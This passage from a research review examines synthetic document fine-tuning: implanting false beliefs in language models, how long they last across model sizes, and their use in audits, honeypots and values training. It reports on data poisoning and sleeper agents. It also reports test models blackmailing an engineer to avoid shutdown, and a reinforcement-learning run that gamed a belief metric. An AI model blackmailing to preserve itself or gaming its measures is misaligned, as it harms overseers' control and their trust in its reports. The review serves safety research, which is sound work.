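Here "initial" is the belief rate right after implanting, "later" is the rate after further training, and "baseline" is the rate before implanting. If the control model's rate changes during further training, its new rate should replace the baseline in the top line.

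Consider an invented example where the starting rates don't match.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before implanting | 5% | 2% |
| Right after implanting | 80% | 95% |
| After further training | 50% | 65% |
| Loss in percentage points | 30 | 30 |
| Retained share | 60% | 68% |
| Loss in log-odds | 1.39 | 2.33 |

The retained shares are

small: (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60

large: (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 0.68

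and the losses in log-odds are

small: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.39

large: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.65/0.35) = 2.33

The implanted belief fell by the same number of percentage points in both models. The large model kept a larger share of its starting level, but the small model's level fell less in log-odds. A researcher could use the same data to report that the models kept the belief equally well or that either one kept it better, depending on the measure.

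The measures rank the models differently because the large model started near 100%, where a big change in log-odds changes the percentage very little. If it had lost only 1.39 in log-odds, as the small model did, its belief rate would still be 83%. Calculating the retained share in log-odds instead of percentages gives 68% for the small model and 66% for the large one, which reverses the order again.

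The retained share in percentages is better for estimating how much of the implanted behaviour users will still see. Log-odds are better for estimating how strongly the new training pushed against the belief, but they can mislead when they are calculated from a belief rate. A rate of 65% might mean that the model leans slightly towards 450°F on every question, or that it firmly answers 450°F on 65% of the questions and 350°F on the rest. Recording the probabilities of both answers would distinguish these cases. The main reason to match models on their baseline and initial rate is that all the measures then rank them in the same order.

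### Older studies of size and forgetting

Research on forgetting in neural networks predates SDF, and its findings on size seem to conflict. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala and colleagues trained language models on a special batch of text and then continued with ordinary training. They measured memory of the batch as the share of its tokens that the model predicted correctly. This share dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so part of the difference may come from good guessing rather than memory.

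Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned pretrained models on one task after another, mostly in image classification. Larger models lost less performance on earlier tasks, as did models pretrained on more data. Larger models' internal representations of different classes were also closer to orthogonal, so they overlapped less.

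In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found instead that larger models forgot more, at sizes between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on a series of instruction tasks and tested whether the models kept their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have forgotten more because they performed much better to begin with.

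That explanation is plausible, since a model near chance has little to lose. Suppose that on a test with four options, a small model falls from 30% to 27% and a large one from 50% to 40%. The small model has lost a tenth of its score and the large one a fifth. But guessing alone scores 25%. After subtracting it, the small model has lost 60% of what it knew and the large one 40%. (These figures are invented.)

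The studies also measured the forgetting of different things (a passage of text, a skill at sorting images and broad benchmark performance), so their results may not conflict. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to an implanted belief. They inserted passages about invented facts into a model's pretraining data and tracked the probability it gave to the relevant words. The probability rose when the model saw a passage and then fell, and this forgetting followed a power law in the number of training steps. Models forgot faster when the inserted text was duplicated, which suggests that the varied documents used in SDF might make a belief last longer as well as generalise better.

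### False beliefs after post-training

The closest published comparison across model sizes is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put false statements into pretraining data and checked whether these still affected the models after post-training. They trained five models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens.

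For the part of the study about beliefs, the researchers planted invented conversations about 100 comparisons. Half compared products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the assistant always preferred the one that the researchers had picked at random. The other half were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. If the planted tokens were divided equally, each comparison received about 1 million, which is at the low end of the range Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a belief.

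Zhang and colleagues then put the models through two stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught them to favour the better of two replies. To test for a belief, the researchers asked a question about the comparison that hadn't appeared in training and didn't need a trigger phrase. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted side.

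After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than models of the same size trained without the planted text. The researchers saw no clear pattern by size. These results are good evidence that a false belief can survive ordinary post-training, but much weaker evidence that model size doesn't affect whether it survives.

Zhang and colleagues give examples of what the models wrote before post-training but no belief rates, so their results don't show how much of the belief post-training removed. Suppose that after post-training, a poisoned model favours the planted answer 15 percentage points more often than its control. The gap may have been 15 points beforehand, in which case the model lost nothing, or 60 points, in which case it lost three quarters. Models of two sizes could therefore end with the same gap after losing very different amounts.

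The five models also differed little in ability despite their range of sizes. Because they all trained on the same relatively small amount of text, their average scores on eight general benchmarks ranged only from 47% for the smallest to 51% for the largest. Fully trained versions of the 1B and 7B models scored 56% and 63%. If greater knowledge helps a model recover the truth, that effect would be hard to see among models with similarly limited knowledge.

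The first problem, but not the second, should be fixable without training new models. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering every size before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Anyone with those models could run the same probability test at all three stages and calculate retained shares.

These beliefs also differ from SDF beliefs in when and how the model learned them. The planted conversations were scattered at random through pretraining, so the model learned that Mont Blanc was taller while it was still learning about mountains. In SDF, the false claim usually comes after the model has a settled answer. The planted conversations only gave the wrong answer in question-and-answer form, without the varied supporting story that a universe context provides.

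In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, and found that the behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models. But ordinary safety data rarely contains the cue, so it does little to counter the behaviour. An implanted belief has no such cue, so it lacks this protection.

Another approach avoids the question of survival by adding the belief afterwards. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) studies how to take a belief update learned from pretraining-style documents and move it to a model that has already had post-training. In its simplest form, a transfer of this kind adds the change in one model's weights to another's:

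new weights = post-trained weights + (pretrained weights after the documents − pretrained weights before them)

Transferring the update could also provide a useful comparison in a persistence experiment. One copy of the pretrained model would learn the claim and then go through post-training, while another would go through post-training first and then receive the update. If the belief is much weaker in the first copy, post-training probably removed some of it. The result would be less clear if the transfer itself weakened the belief.

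### Forgetting during pretraining

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tracked forgetting over much longer training runs. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, each between 1 and 256 times. They trained matching models without the insertions as controls.

In six of the 1B models, which trained on 100 billion tokens, the insertions appeared during only part of training. The researchers tested saved copies of these models every 2,000 steps, using the texts inserted 256 times. Memorisation rose while the models were being trained on these texts and decayed after the last insertion. When all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed memorisation of the texts. When they came in the last quarter, the finished model had memorised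 the texts better than a model trained on them throughout.

A model can therefore forget text it has seen 256 times, even if nothing in its later training contradicts that text. However, the models with early insertions then trained on about 75 billion tokens of other text. A developer's fine-tuning after SDF may use far less, so the decay might hardly be noticeable. Learning rates also fell during pretraining, so early insertions were followed by larger updates, as well as more of them, than late ones.

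Wei and colleagues made these forgetting curves only for 1B models. They compared memorisation in 1B and 8B models at the end of a training run in which the insertions appeared throughout, and found that the 8B model memorised texts after fewer repetitions. For biographies that appeared 16 times among 500 billion tokens, a membership inference score based on the training loss was 0.90 in the 8B model and 0.70 in the 1B model, where 0.5 is chance. At 256 repetitions, both scored 1.0.

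With 16 copies placed at random, the last one appears on average about 29 billion tokens before training ends, so the 8B model's score reflects some persistence as well as learning. Its higher score could come from learning more from each copy, forgetting less between copies, or both. Repeating the early-insertion experiment with 8B models would separate these explanations and begin to show how size affects forgetting in this setting.

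Whether a text counted as forgotten also depended on how forgetting was measured. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave detectably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages it had seen four times, but when it was asked to continue passages word for word, a difference appeared only for those it had seen at least 16 times. Similarly, a model could stop stating a belief while still giving "450" a much higher probability than it originally did.

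### Deliberate unlearning

If a belief fades on its own, it may fade too slowly to reveal differences between model sizes. Unlearning experiments make the loss larger and faster. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared unlearning in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget a tenth of the examples. They scored answers by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models learned the answers better. According to the fitted curves, a model 14 times larger scored about twice as high on the original questions but only about a third higher on reworded ones.

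This advantage disappeared after unlearning. The researchers tested an existing method, SimNPO, and their own, MASC. With both, scores for the forgotten answers were similar across model sizes. They conclude that the amount of memory left after unlearning is largely independent of scale.

Subtracting each model's baseline complicates this result. Before learning about the invented authors, the 0.5B model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the 7B model scored 0.43. After unlearning with SimNPO, the fitted curve gives about 0.38 for both. The small model ended well above its starting score and the large model slightly below, so it looks as though only the small model kept any of what it had learned.

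That would also be too simple, because ROUGE scores partly reflect style. A model that has learned to answer "The author's full name is..." shares several words with the correct answer even if it gets the name wrong, and unlearning a tenth of the examples needn't remove the style. A better baseline is a model fine-tuned on only the other nine tenths. Di Gennaro and colleagues report this baseline for Llama 2 7B, which scored 0.40 on the answers it had never seen. If the Qwen models behave similarly, about 0.38 may be roughly the score that style alone produces, and the models would have ended with similar scores because they had all lost nearly everything the test could detect.

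MASC's stopping rule also makes models of different sizes more likely to end with similar scores. For each token of an answer, MASC compares the model's score for the correct token with its scores for the strongest alternatives. Training stops when the correct token no longer dominates at enough positions. Because every model trains until it meets this same condition, the number of steps each size needed would be a better measure of persistence than the final score. The fits after unlearning are also weak, with r² between 0.34 and 0.45, and cover only four sizes.

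Even a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. In a separate experiment, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested a 7B model that had unlearned text from the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning method was SimNPO, the model scored 0 out of 100 for reciting the text. After the researchers quantised the model, storing each weight in only 4 bits, the score rose to 71, whereas with MASC it stayed at about 1. SimNPO had evidently suppressed the text with weight changes so small that rounding removed them.

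An experimenter who finds that an implanted belief has disappeared should therefore check whether it comes back. One quick test is to quantise the model. Another is to train it again on a few hundred of the original documents and see whether it learns the belief faster than a model that never had it. If larger models stop stating the belief but relearn it unusually fast, they have kept more of it than the belief rate suggests. A model's original knowledge can also remain without showing in its answers. For instance, learned denials did not last once Mayne and colleagues stopped training on them.

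### Interference between facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the content of later training matters more than its quantity. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it knew from pretraining, which were held out of fine-tuning, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed high.

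To find the cause, they taught models which country each invented place belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds perfectly. When they learned a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while codes lowered it by no more than 4. If a shortage of storage were the cause, both kinds should have done similar damage.

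The damage also rose gradually as the names became more similar to those of real cities. The researchers replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with pieces of code and measured how close the resulting names were to real cities in the original model's activations. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each type.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
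|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a lookup-table model of memory much like the one behind AlphaEdit. A matrix W again acts on a key vector k for each subject. Each answer y has its own vector u_y, and its score is u_y · Wk. When training adds a new fact with key k_new and answer a, the score for answer y about an old subject changes by

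η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. If this overlap is zero, learning the new fact does not affect the old one, however strongly the model learns it. Bergadena overlaps with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model slightly towards putting Milan in Greece.

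Across many new facts, these pushes accumulate. The researchers derive an approximate rule for the chance that the model forgets an old fact:

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

The function g falls as the quantity in brackets rises. The margin m is the old answer's lead over the next-best answer, d is the number of dimensions in the key vectors, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject.

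If the implanted belief is that cakes bake at 450°F, that belief is the old fact in the rule, and m is the lead of "450" over "350". Training on customer-service conversations about phone bills should weaken the belief only a little, because the subject hardly overlaps with cakes. Recipes for bread and biscuits should weaken it more, even if they never mention cakes. Real cake recipes should weaken it most, since the overlap is almost complete and they all favour the same rival answer. The rule was not designed for this last case, where the new data contradicts the stored fact.

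The rule mostly implies that larger models should keep implanted facts better. Their vectors usually have more dimensions, so d is larger. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions doubles √d, which protects a fact as much as doubling its margin would. If g were the tail of a normal distribution, a fact with a 16% chance of being forgotten in the narrower model would have a chance of about 2% in the wider one. Larger models also tend to be trained with smaller learning rates, and their representations overlap less if the finding by Ramasesh and colleagues carries over to facts.

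A large model could instead have a narrow margin. If it learned 350°F thoroughly in pretraining, it may still give that answer almost as much probability as the implanted one after SDF. Matching belief rates wouldn't fully remove this difference, because models with the same rate can have different margins. It would help to measure the log-likelihood difference between the two answers in each model before further training.

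Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, meaning that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting but not how much. They report the same trends in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the size effect comes from the formula, not from a controlled comparison. They measured damage to facts that the model had recalled reliably since pretraining, so it is unclear whether a belief implanted in a single fine-tuning run behaves the same way.

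Their experiments do suggest that the method of later training matters. When they updated only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right format but picked up 1% of the new facts, and accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93%. Updating only the feed-forward (MLP) layers reduced that accuracy as much as updating the whole model. The effect was smaller with more realistic data. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples of instructions and replies, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 0.9 points when they updated only the attention layers. An implanted belief might therefore survive one developer's post-training but not another's, even if both use the same data.

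### Returning to the pretrained answer

Interference can push a belief in any direction, whereas the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe would pull it back towards the pretrained answer. They first fine-tuned models towards one kind of output, such as positive film reviews or safe answers, and then towards the opposite. The scores fell quickly until the models were close to their pretrained behaviour, then more slowly. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the early fall was steeper in the larger ones.

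If implanted beliefs behave like this, a large model should return to 350°F sooner than a small one. But the further training in these experiments taught the opposite behaviour, and larger models tend to learn new material faster. A steeper fall may therefore reflect faster learning rather than a stronger pull towards pretraining. The slowdown near the pretrained level is better evidence for elasticity, because learning speed alone doesn't explain why a model would slow down there.

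An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a third temperature. After implanting 450°F in models of several sizes, they would train one copy of each on recipes that use 350°F and another on matching recipes that use 300°F. If larger models learn both temperatures faster by the same factor, general learning speed explains their advantage. If their advantage is greater for 350°F, something left over from pretraining is helping them relearn it. The experimenter would also need to measure the original model's preference for 350°F over 300°F at each size, since a larger model may start with a stronger one.

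Training on unrelated text gives a cleaner test, because nothing in it teaches a baking temperature. Elasticity predicts that larger models will lose more of the belief there, while the interference rule predicts that, with equal margins and overlap, they will lose less. The answers that replace 450°F would also help distinguish the two. Ji and colleagues would expect models to drift back to 350°F. Interference alone would not particularly favour the correct temperature unless it was already the closest rival, so some models might settle on 400°F or 375°F instead.

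## Uses, side effects and risks

Safety researchers implant beliefs for several purposes, which require different degrees of uptake, depth and persistence. A belief that fades under further training can still be useful in a short experiment, but it would be a poor safeguard in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

### Test models for auditors

In an alignment audit, auditors look for goals or habits that a model's developers didn't intend it to have. To test an auditing technique, researchers need a model with a hidden trait that they know about and the auditors don't. Sutradhar and Roger cite *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), as an example of using SDF models for this purpose.

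A test model for auditing needs high uptake, because auditors can't find a trait that the model never acquired. The trait must also be deep enough to affect the model's behaviour when nobody asks about it. Persistence matters mainly when the model goes through safety training between the implanting run and the audit. The published results on uptake give no reason to avoid large models here, and a large test model is a better stand-in for the systems that auditors will eventually examine.

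### Honeypots

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers don't want. Testers can stage a situation, called a honeypot, to get such a model to do something observable. In a proof of concept, Wang and colleagues used SDF to implant beliefs that led misaligned models to take specific, detectable actions.

This use requires a deeper belief than an audit does, because the model may examine its situation before it acts. In an invented example, one model believes the trap is real in 60% of runs and misbehaves only in a tenth of those. Another believes it every time and misbehaves in 6% of runs. Both misbehave in 6% of runs overall, but the first is more dangerous when it believes the stakes are real. The belief hardly needs to persist, because the test can immediately follow the fine-tuning that implants it.

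The model also has to recall the implanted belief during the test. Practitioners have found that a model may state an implanted fact when asked but ignore it in the task where it was supposed to matter. One team had the most success when it put its test prompts at the start of the training documents, but this made some models answer in the style of the documents, and the team largely stopped doing it. The team suspects that failure to recall the belief is mainly a problem for smaller models, because larger ones represent a concept in a way that depends less on context. Larger models may also be better at recognising a staged situation, so size could help with recall but make the test less convincing.

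Researchers have also proposed giving misaligned models false beliefs about their deployment conditions. The models would need to hold these beliefs at least as deeply as those implanted for a honeypot.

### Replacing hazardous knowledge

Wang and colleagues also tried to overwrite dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning models on false information about hazardous topics. The models almost always gave the false information instead of the truth, even in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The models' other abilities were unaffected.

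If a developer keeps the weights private, users can only talk to the model, so it must adopt the false belief reliably and keep it when users argue against it. An attacker with access to published weights can also fine-tune the model on correct information, and the outcome then depends on whether the belief survives that training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a failed attempt at this second, harder task. Its main method is to filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, and the researchers expected false documents about biological threats to add protection. For one version of these documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet radically rewrote the source text and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The false documents seemed to make models slightly slower to learn the dangerous material in a fine-tuning attack, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that they improved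 on filtering alone. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy tests of biothreat knowledge.

One possible reason is that a filtered model has little hazardous knowledge to overwrite. A false document on an unfamiliar subject contains real vocabulary and background, which the model can learn along with the errors. If so, false documents are better suited to a model that already knows the subject, as the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment did.

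One safety researcher suggested a stricter test than jailbreaks. The experimenter would teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell 50 of them from true ones, and check whether it can then pick out the other 50. An attacker who knows part of a subject could use similar training to recover the rest. A larger model may also know more related facts from which to work out the truth, so its developer would have to falsify more of them consistently.

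### Teaching a model its developer's values

In the most prominent commercial use of these documents, Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about their constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants them to have. This use doesn't involve a false claim about the world. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's account of this training, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where blackmailing an engineer would let the model avoid a shutdown. Training on constitutional documents, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few if any of the stories were about blackmail, so the effect must have spread from other situations.

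Models learned the constitution's content less well when the researchers turned the same documents into conversations. The researchers suggest that a model mostly acquires knowledge from documents in pretraining and learns from conversations how to use that knowledge. Training on conversations might therefore teach the model that the assistant tends to make things up about this subject.

Depth is the main requirement, because a model that can recite its principles may not act on them. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test, but even Claude Opus 4.5 still answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently.

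It also matters whether the effects last, because developers keep training a model after training it on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, and the benefit of the documents remained. But this training rewarded harmlessness, which the constitution also encourages.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training works against earlier training. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. The researchers then tested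 the models on cases where the principles led to different choices.

After training on the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 billion parameters (12 billion active), followed it in 90% of these cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The two versions still described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

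This study is one of the few to compare how documents affect behaviour at different model sizes. After training on 50 million tokens of charter documents, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter in 65% of the conflicting cases, compared with 22% for a control. The same amount had no effect on Gemma 3 4B. Size gave much less protection against contrary examples, since a 2% share of them reversed the charter preference at 12B, 27B and 110B. Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences between sizes are weak evidence.

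The larger models also applied the charter more often, though not reliably, to situations that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. For two clauses that appeared in the documents but not in the examples, charter training raised compliance from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. These models come from different families, so the gap may not be due to size.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on first. This agrees with the charter results for ambiguous examples. A developer can apparently use documents to determine which values a model learns from ambiguous examples, but shouldn't expect the documents to outweigh examples that conflict with them.

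### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Ordinary SDF needs new documents and a new training run for each claim or group of claims, which is slow when an auditor wants to try many. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-conditioned SDF trains one model to believe any fact placed in a marked field of its system prompt.

Each training example consists of a system prompt that states a fact in the marked field, then a document that assumes the fact is true. The training loss covers only the document. The researchers want the model to learn the general rule that anything in the field is true in its world, and they test it on facts that were not in its training data.

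Models trained only on documents learned this rule too broadly and also went along with false claims when the field was missing. They scored at least 0.56 on the researchers' measure of this leakage, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF. The researchers added documents with true facts so that models wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions, some with an empty or irrelevant field, along with the original model's answers.

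On simple questions about unseen facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. At that rate, another 90,000 facts would leave little room for further gains. In a separate analysis that counted only answers that didn't name the prompt as their source, the rates were lower, at about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000.

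Each fact had 100 documents, so adding facts also added documents. But the variety of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents. With 40 facts, raising the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 increased belief without citation only from 0.28 to 0.32.

The belief held up less well when users disagreed than one implanted by ordinary SDF. After a user rejected the claim twice, the trained model still maintained it in 47% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

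The researchers also used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from naming its source. They rewarded it only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the field or the system prompt, even in its reasoning. The model then held on to the claim in more conversations (55%) and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. The training also made the belief rate less trustworthy, because it rewarded what the belief rate measures. In one failed run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning.

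### Looking for hidden doubt

A model could learn to hide its doubts under this reward, so Sutradhar and Roger looked for them with the Jacobian lens, which reads words off a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it describes how the activations in the final layer would change if those in an earlier layer changed slightly. If h is the activation vector at some middle layer, the lens computes

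token scores = U · norm(Jh)

where J is an estimate of the Jacobian, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U turns final activations into a score for each possible token.

At each position, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of English and Chinese words for falsehood or error. The table gives the average count just after each model read a fact in the marked field.

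| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | Its own implanted claim | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model gave almost no sign of doubting the false facts. Refitting the lens to each trained model didn't change this, so the result is unlikely to come from a lens that no longer fit the model.

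Training also lowered the readings for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model may have learned to stop flagging what the system prompt contains rather than to believe it. The readings also did not predict which facts the model would defend when challenged, except after reinforcement learning, when the correlation was −0.37. A low reading is therefore fairly weak evidence of belief.

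The first attempts to use the method in audits produced negative results. Sutradhar and Roger used a blackmail scenario like the one in Anthropic's research. Qwen3-8B was unsuitable because the original model blackmailed in only 1 of 400 runs. The trained version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact. When the researchers added a statement that the scenario was a real deployment, the marked field had no clear advantage over plain text. The model blackmailed in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the marked field, 13 with it in the ordinary system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message.

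Training had also changed the behaviour that the audit was supposed to measure. The untrained 27B model blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240. An auditor who used the trained model as a stand-in for the original would have greatly underestimated the rate of blackmail.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that more capable models may be harder to convince because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at introspection. They leave open whether more training facts could offset the better introspection. The 27B model fits the warning, since it usually named the prompt as its source. In ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the model can't see such a source, so the warning doesn't contradict the evidence that larger models take up SDF beliefs well.

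### Side effects in the model

Besides causing the unprompted mentions that the masked tag and added web pages are meant to prevent, SDF can make some models fail to end their replies properly. The replies trail off into random tokens or text that resembles a training document. In one team's experiments, this happened in 2–10% of replies from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5, so model size alone doesn't explain it.

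Fine-tuning can also leave traces that an observer can read without mentioning the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a simple way to find them. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average(h after − h before)

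They then translated δ into words, or added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on the cake documents, δ translated into words such as "culinary". When they added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began a text about a cake-baking method.

With this information, an auditing agent built on GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The study covered 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, 20 of which were SDF models. The agent's success is a problem for using such models to test auditing techniques, because a technique could succeed by detecting a narrow training run, then fail on a trait that a model picked up during ordinary training.

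The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to an idea that all the documents share. When they removed the difference from the activations, the model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing other text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the implanted beliefs less well. A researcher comparing model sizes should therefore use the same mixture at every size.

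A third side effect concerns the model's sense of what exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Grafting*, devised a test that asks whether a named thing is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Sutradhar and Roger ran this test on Qwen3-8B with 24 real things and 24 invented ones of the same kinds, such as the real mineral olivine and the invented mineral orrenite. The separation score is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. They ran a similar comparison with famous fiction, such as Hogwarts.

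| | Original | Ordinary SDF | Prompt-conditioned SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average p, real things | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| Average p, invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Separation, invented things | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |
| Separation, famous fiction | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.985 |

The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on one claim. These models didn't become more likely to reject real things, but they became much more likely to accept invented things unrelated to their training. The ordinary questions in the prompt-conditioned training mix may have helped limit the damage in models trained on it.

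Credulity could distort measurements of belief. If a model accepts almost any unfamiliar name as real, its belief in an invented dwarf planet may come only partly from the documents about that planet. Experimenters can check for this by asking about invented things that appear in no training document. They should do so at every model size, since nobody has established whether small models become more credulous than large ones.

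### False data in updates

Developers keep models current by training them on newer text, and some of that text will be false. Updates mostly cover recent events, and models adopt claims about these most easily. Attaching a warning to false text may not stop a model from believing it. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, training on documents marked as false implanted beliefs almost as well as training on unmarked ones. An article that retells a hoax at length and then calls it false resembles those marked documents.

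An occasional error in the training data is unlikely to implant a false belief, since SDF typically needs thousands of documents. A deliberate campaign is a more serious threat. Anyone can generate thousands of consistent, varied documents for less than $100, so the main obstacle is getting them into the training data. Larger models may be little better protected, since the number of documents needed to plant a triggered behaviour barely grew with model size, and planted false beliefs outlasted post-training at every size tested.

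A developer could watch for this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to rival answers to a fixed set of questions before and after each update. Questions about recent events need extra care because the model has no earlier answer to use as a baseline. The charter experiment suggests testing the model's behaviour as well as its answers.

### Whether developers should deceive models

When Wang and colleagues published their method, an alignment researcher objected that deliberately misleading models would create an adversarial relationship with them and make them more paranoid and distressed. He also thought the implanted beliefs would be brittle, and compared the models to Soviet party members, who learned to repeat official facts on the right occasions but may not have believed them.

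One of the method's developers replied that the concerns about trust and distress apply only to models in wide use, and that disclosure would mostly resolve them there. Developers could tell such a model that its training included some false material without saying which claims were false. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, meant to hinder anyone hoping to build a weapon. Students would have little reason to distrust the professor on other subjects.

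The critic didn't find disclosure reassuring. Pretraining text inevitably contains lies and spam, but the developer chooses the fine-tuning data, which is one of the few ways to tell a model something reliable. Admitting that this data contains lies could lead the model to doubt all of it. That could cause practical problems if developers later want to make agreements with a model, because the model would need to trust their promises.

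The developer answered that a research model has few running copies, and that laboratories already routinely give such models false information, for example by inventing a criminal motive to see whether the model refuses. He hoped to preserve trust with models that act in the real world. But he conceded that the boundary between research and deployed models is hard to maintain, because a deployed model might suspect that it is a research model in a test.

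The evidence is mainly about brittleness. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, explaining synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to models didn't weaken their implanted beliefs or enable them to identify those beliefs, so telling a model in general terms that it has implanted beliefs probably wouldn't spoil the intended effect. The same result strengthens the critic's point about trust, because a model that has been told some of its beliefs are false, but can't identify which, has a reason to doubt the true ones too.
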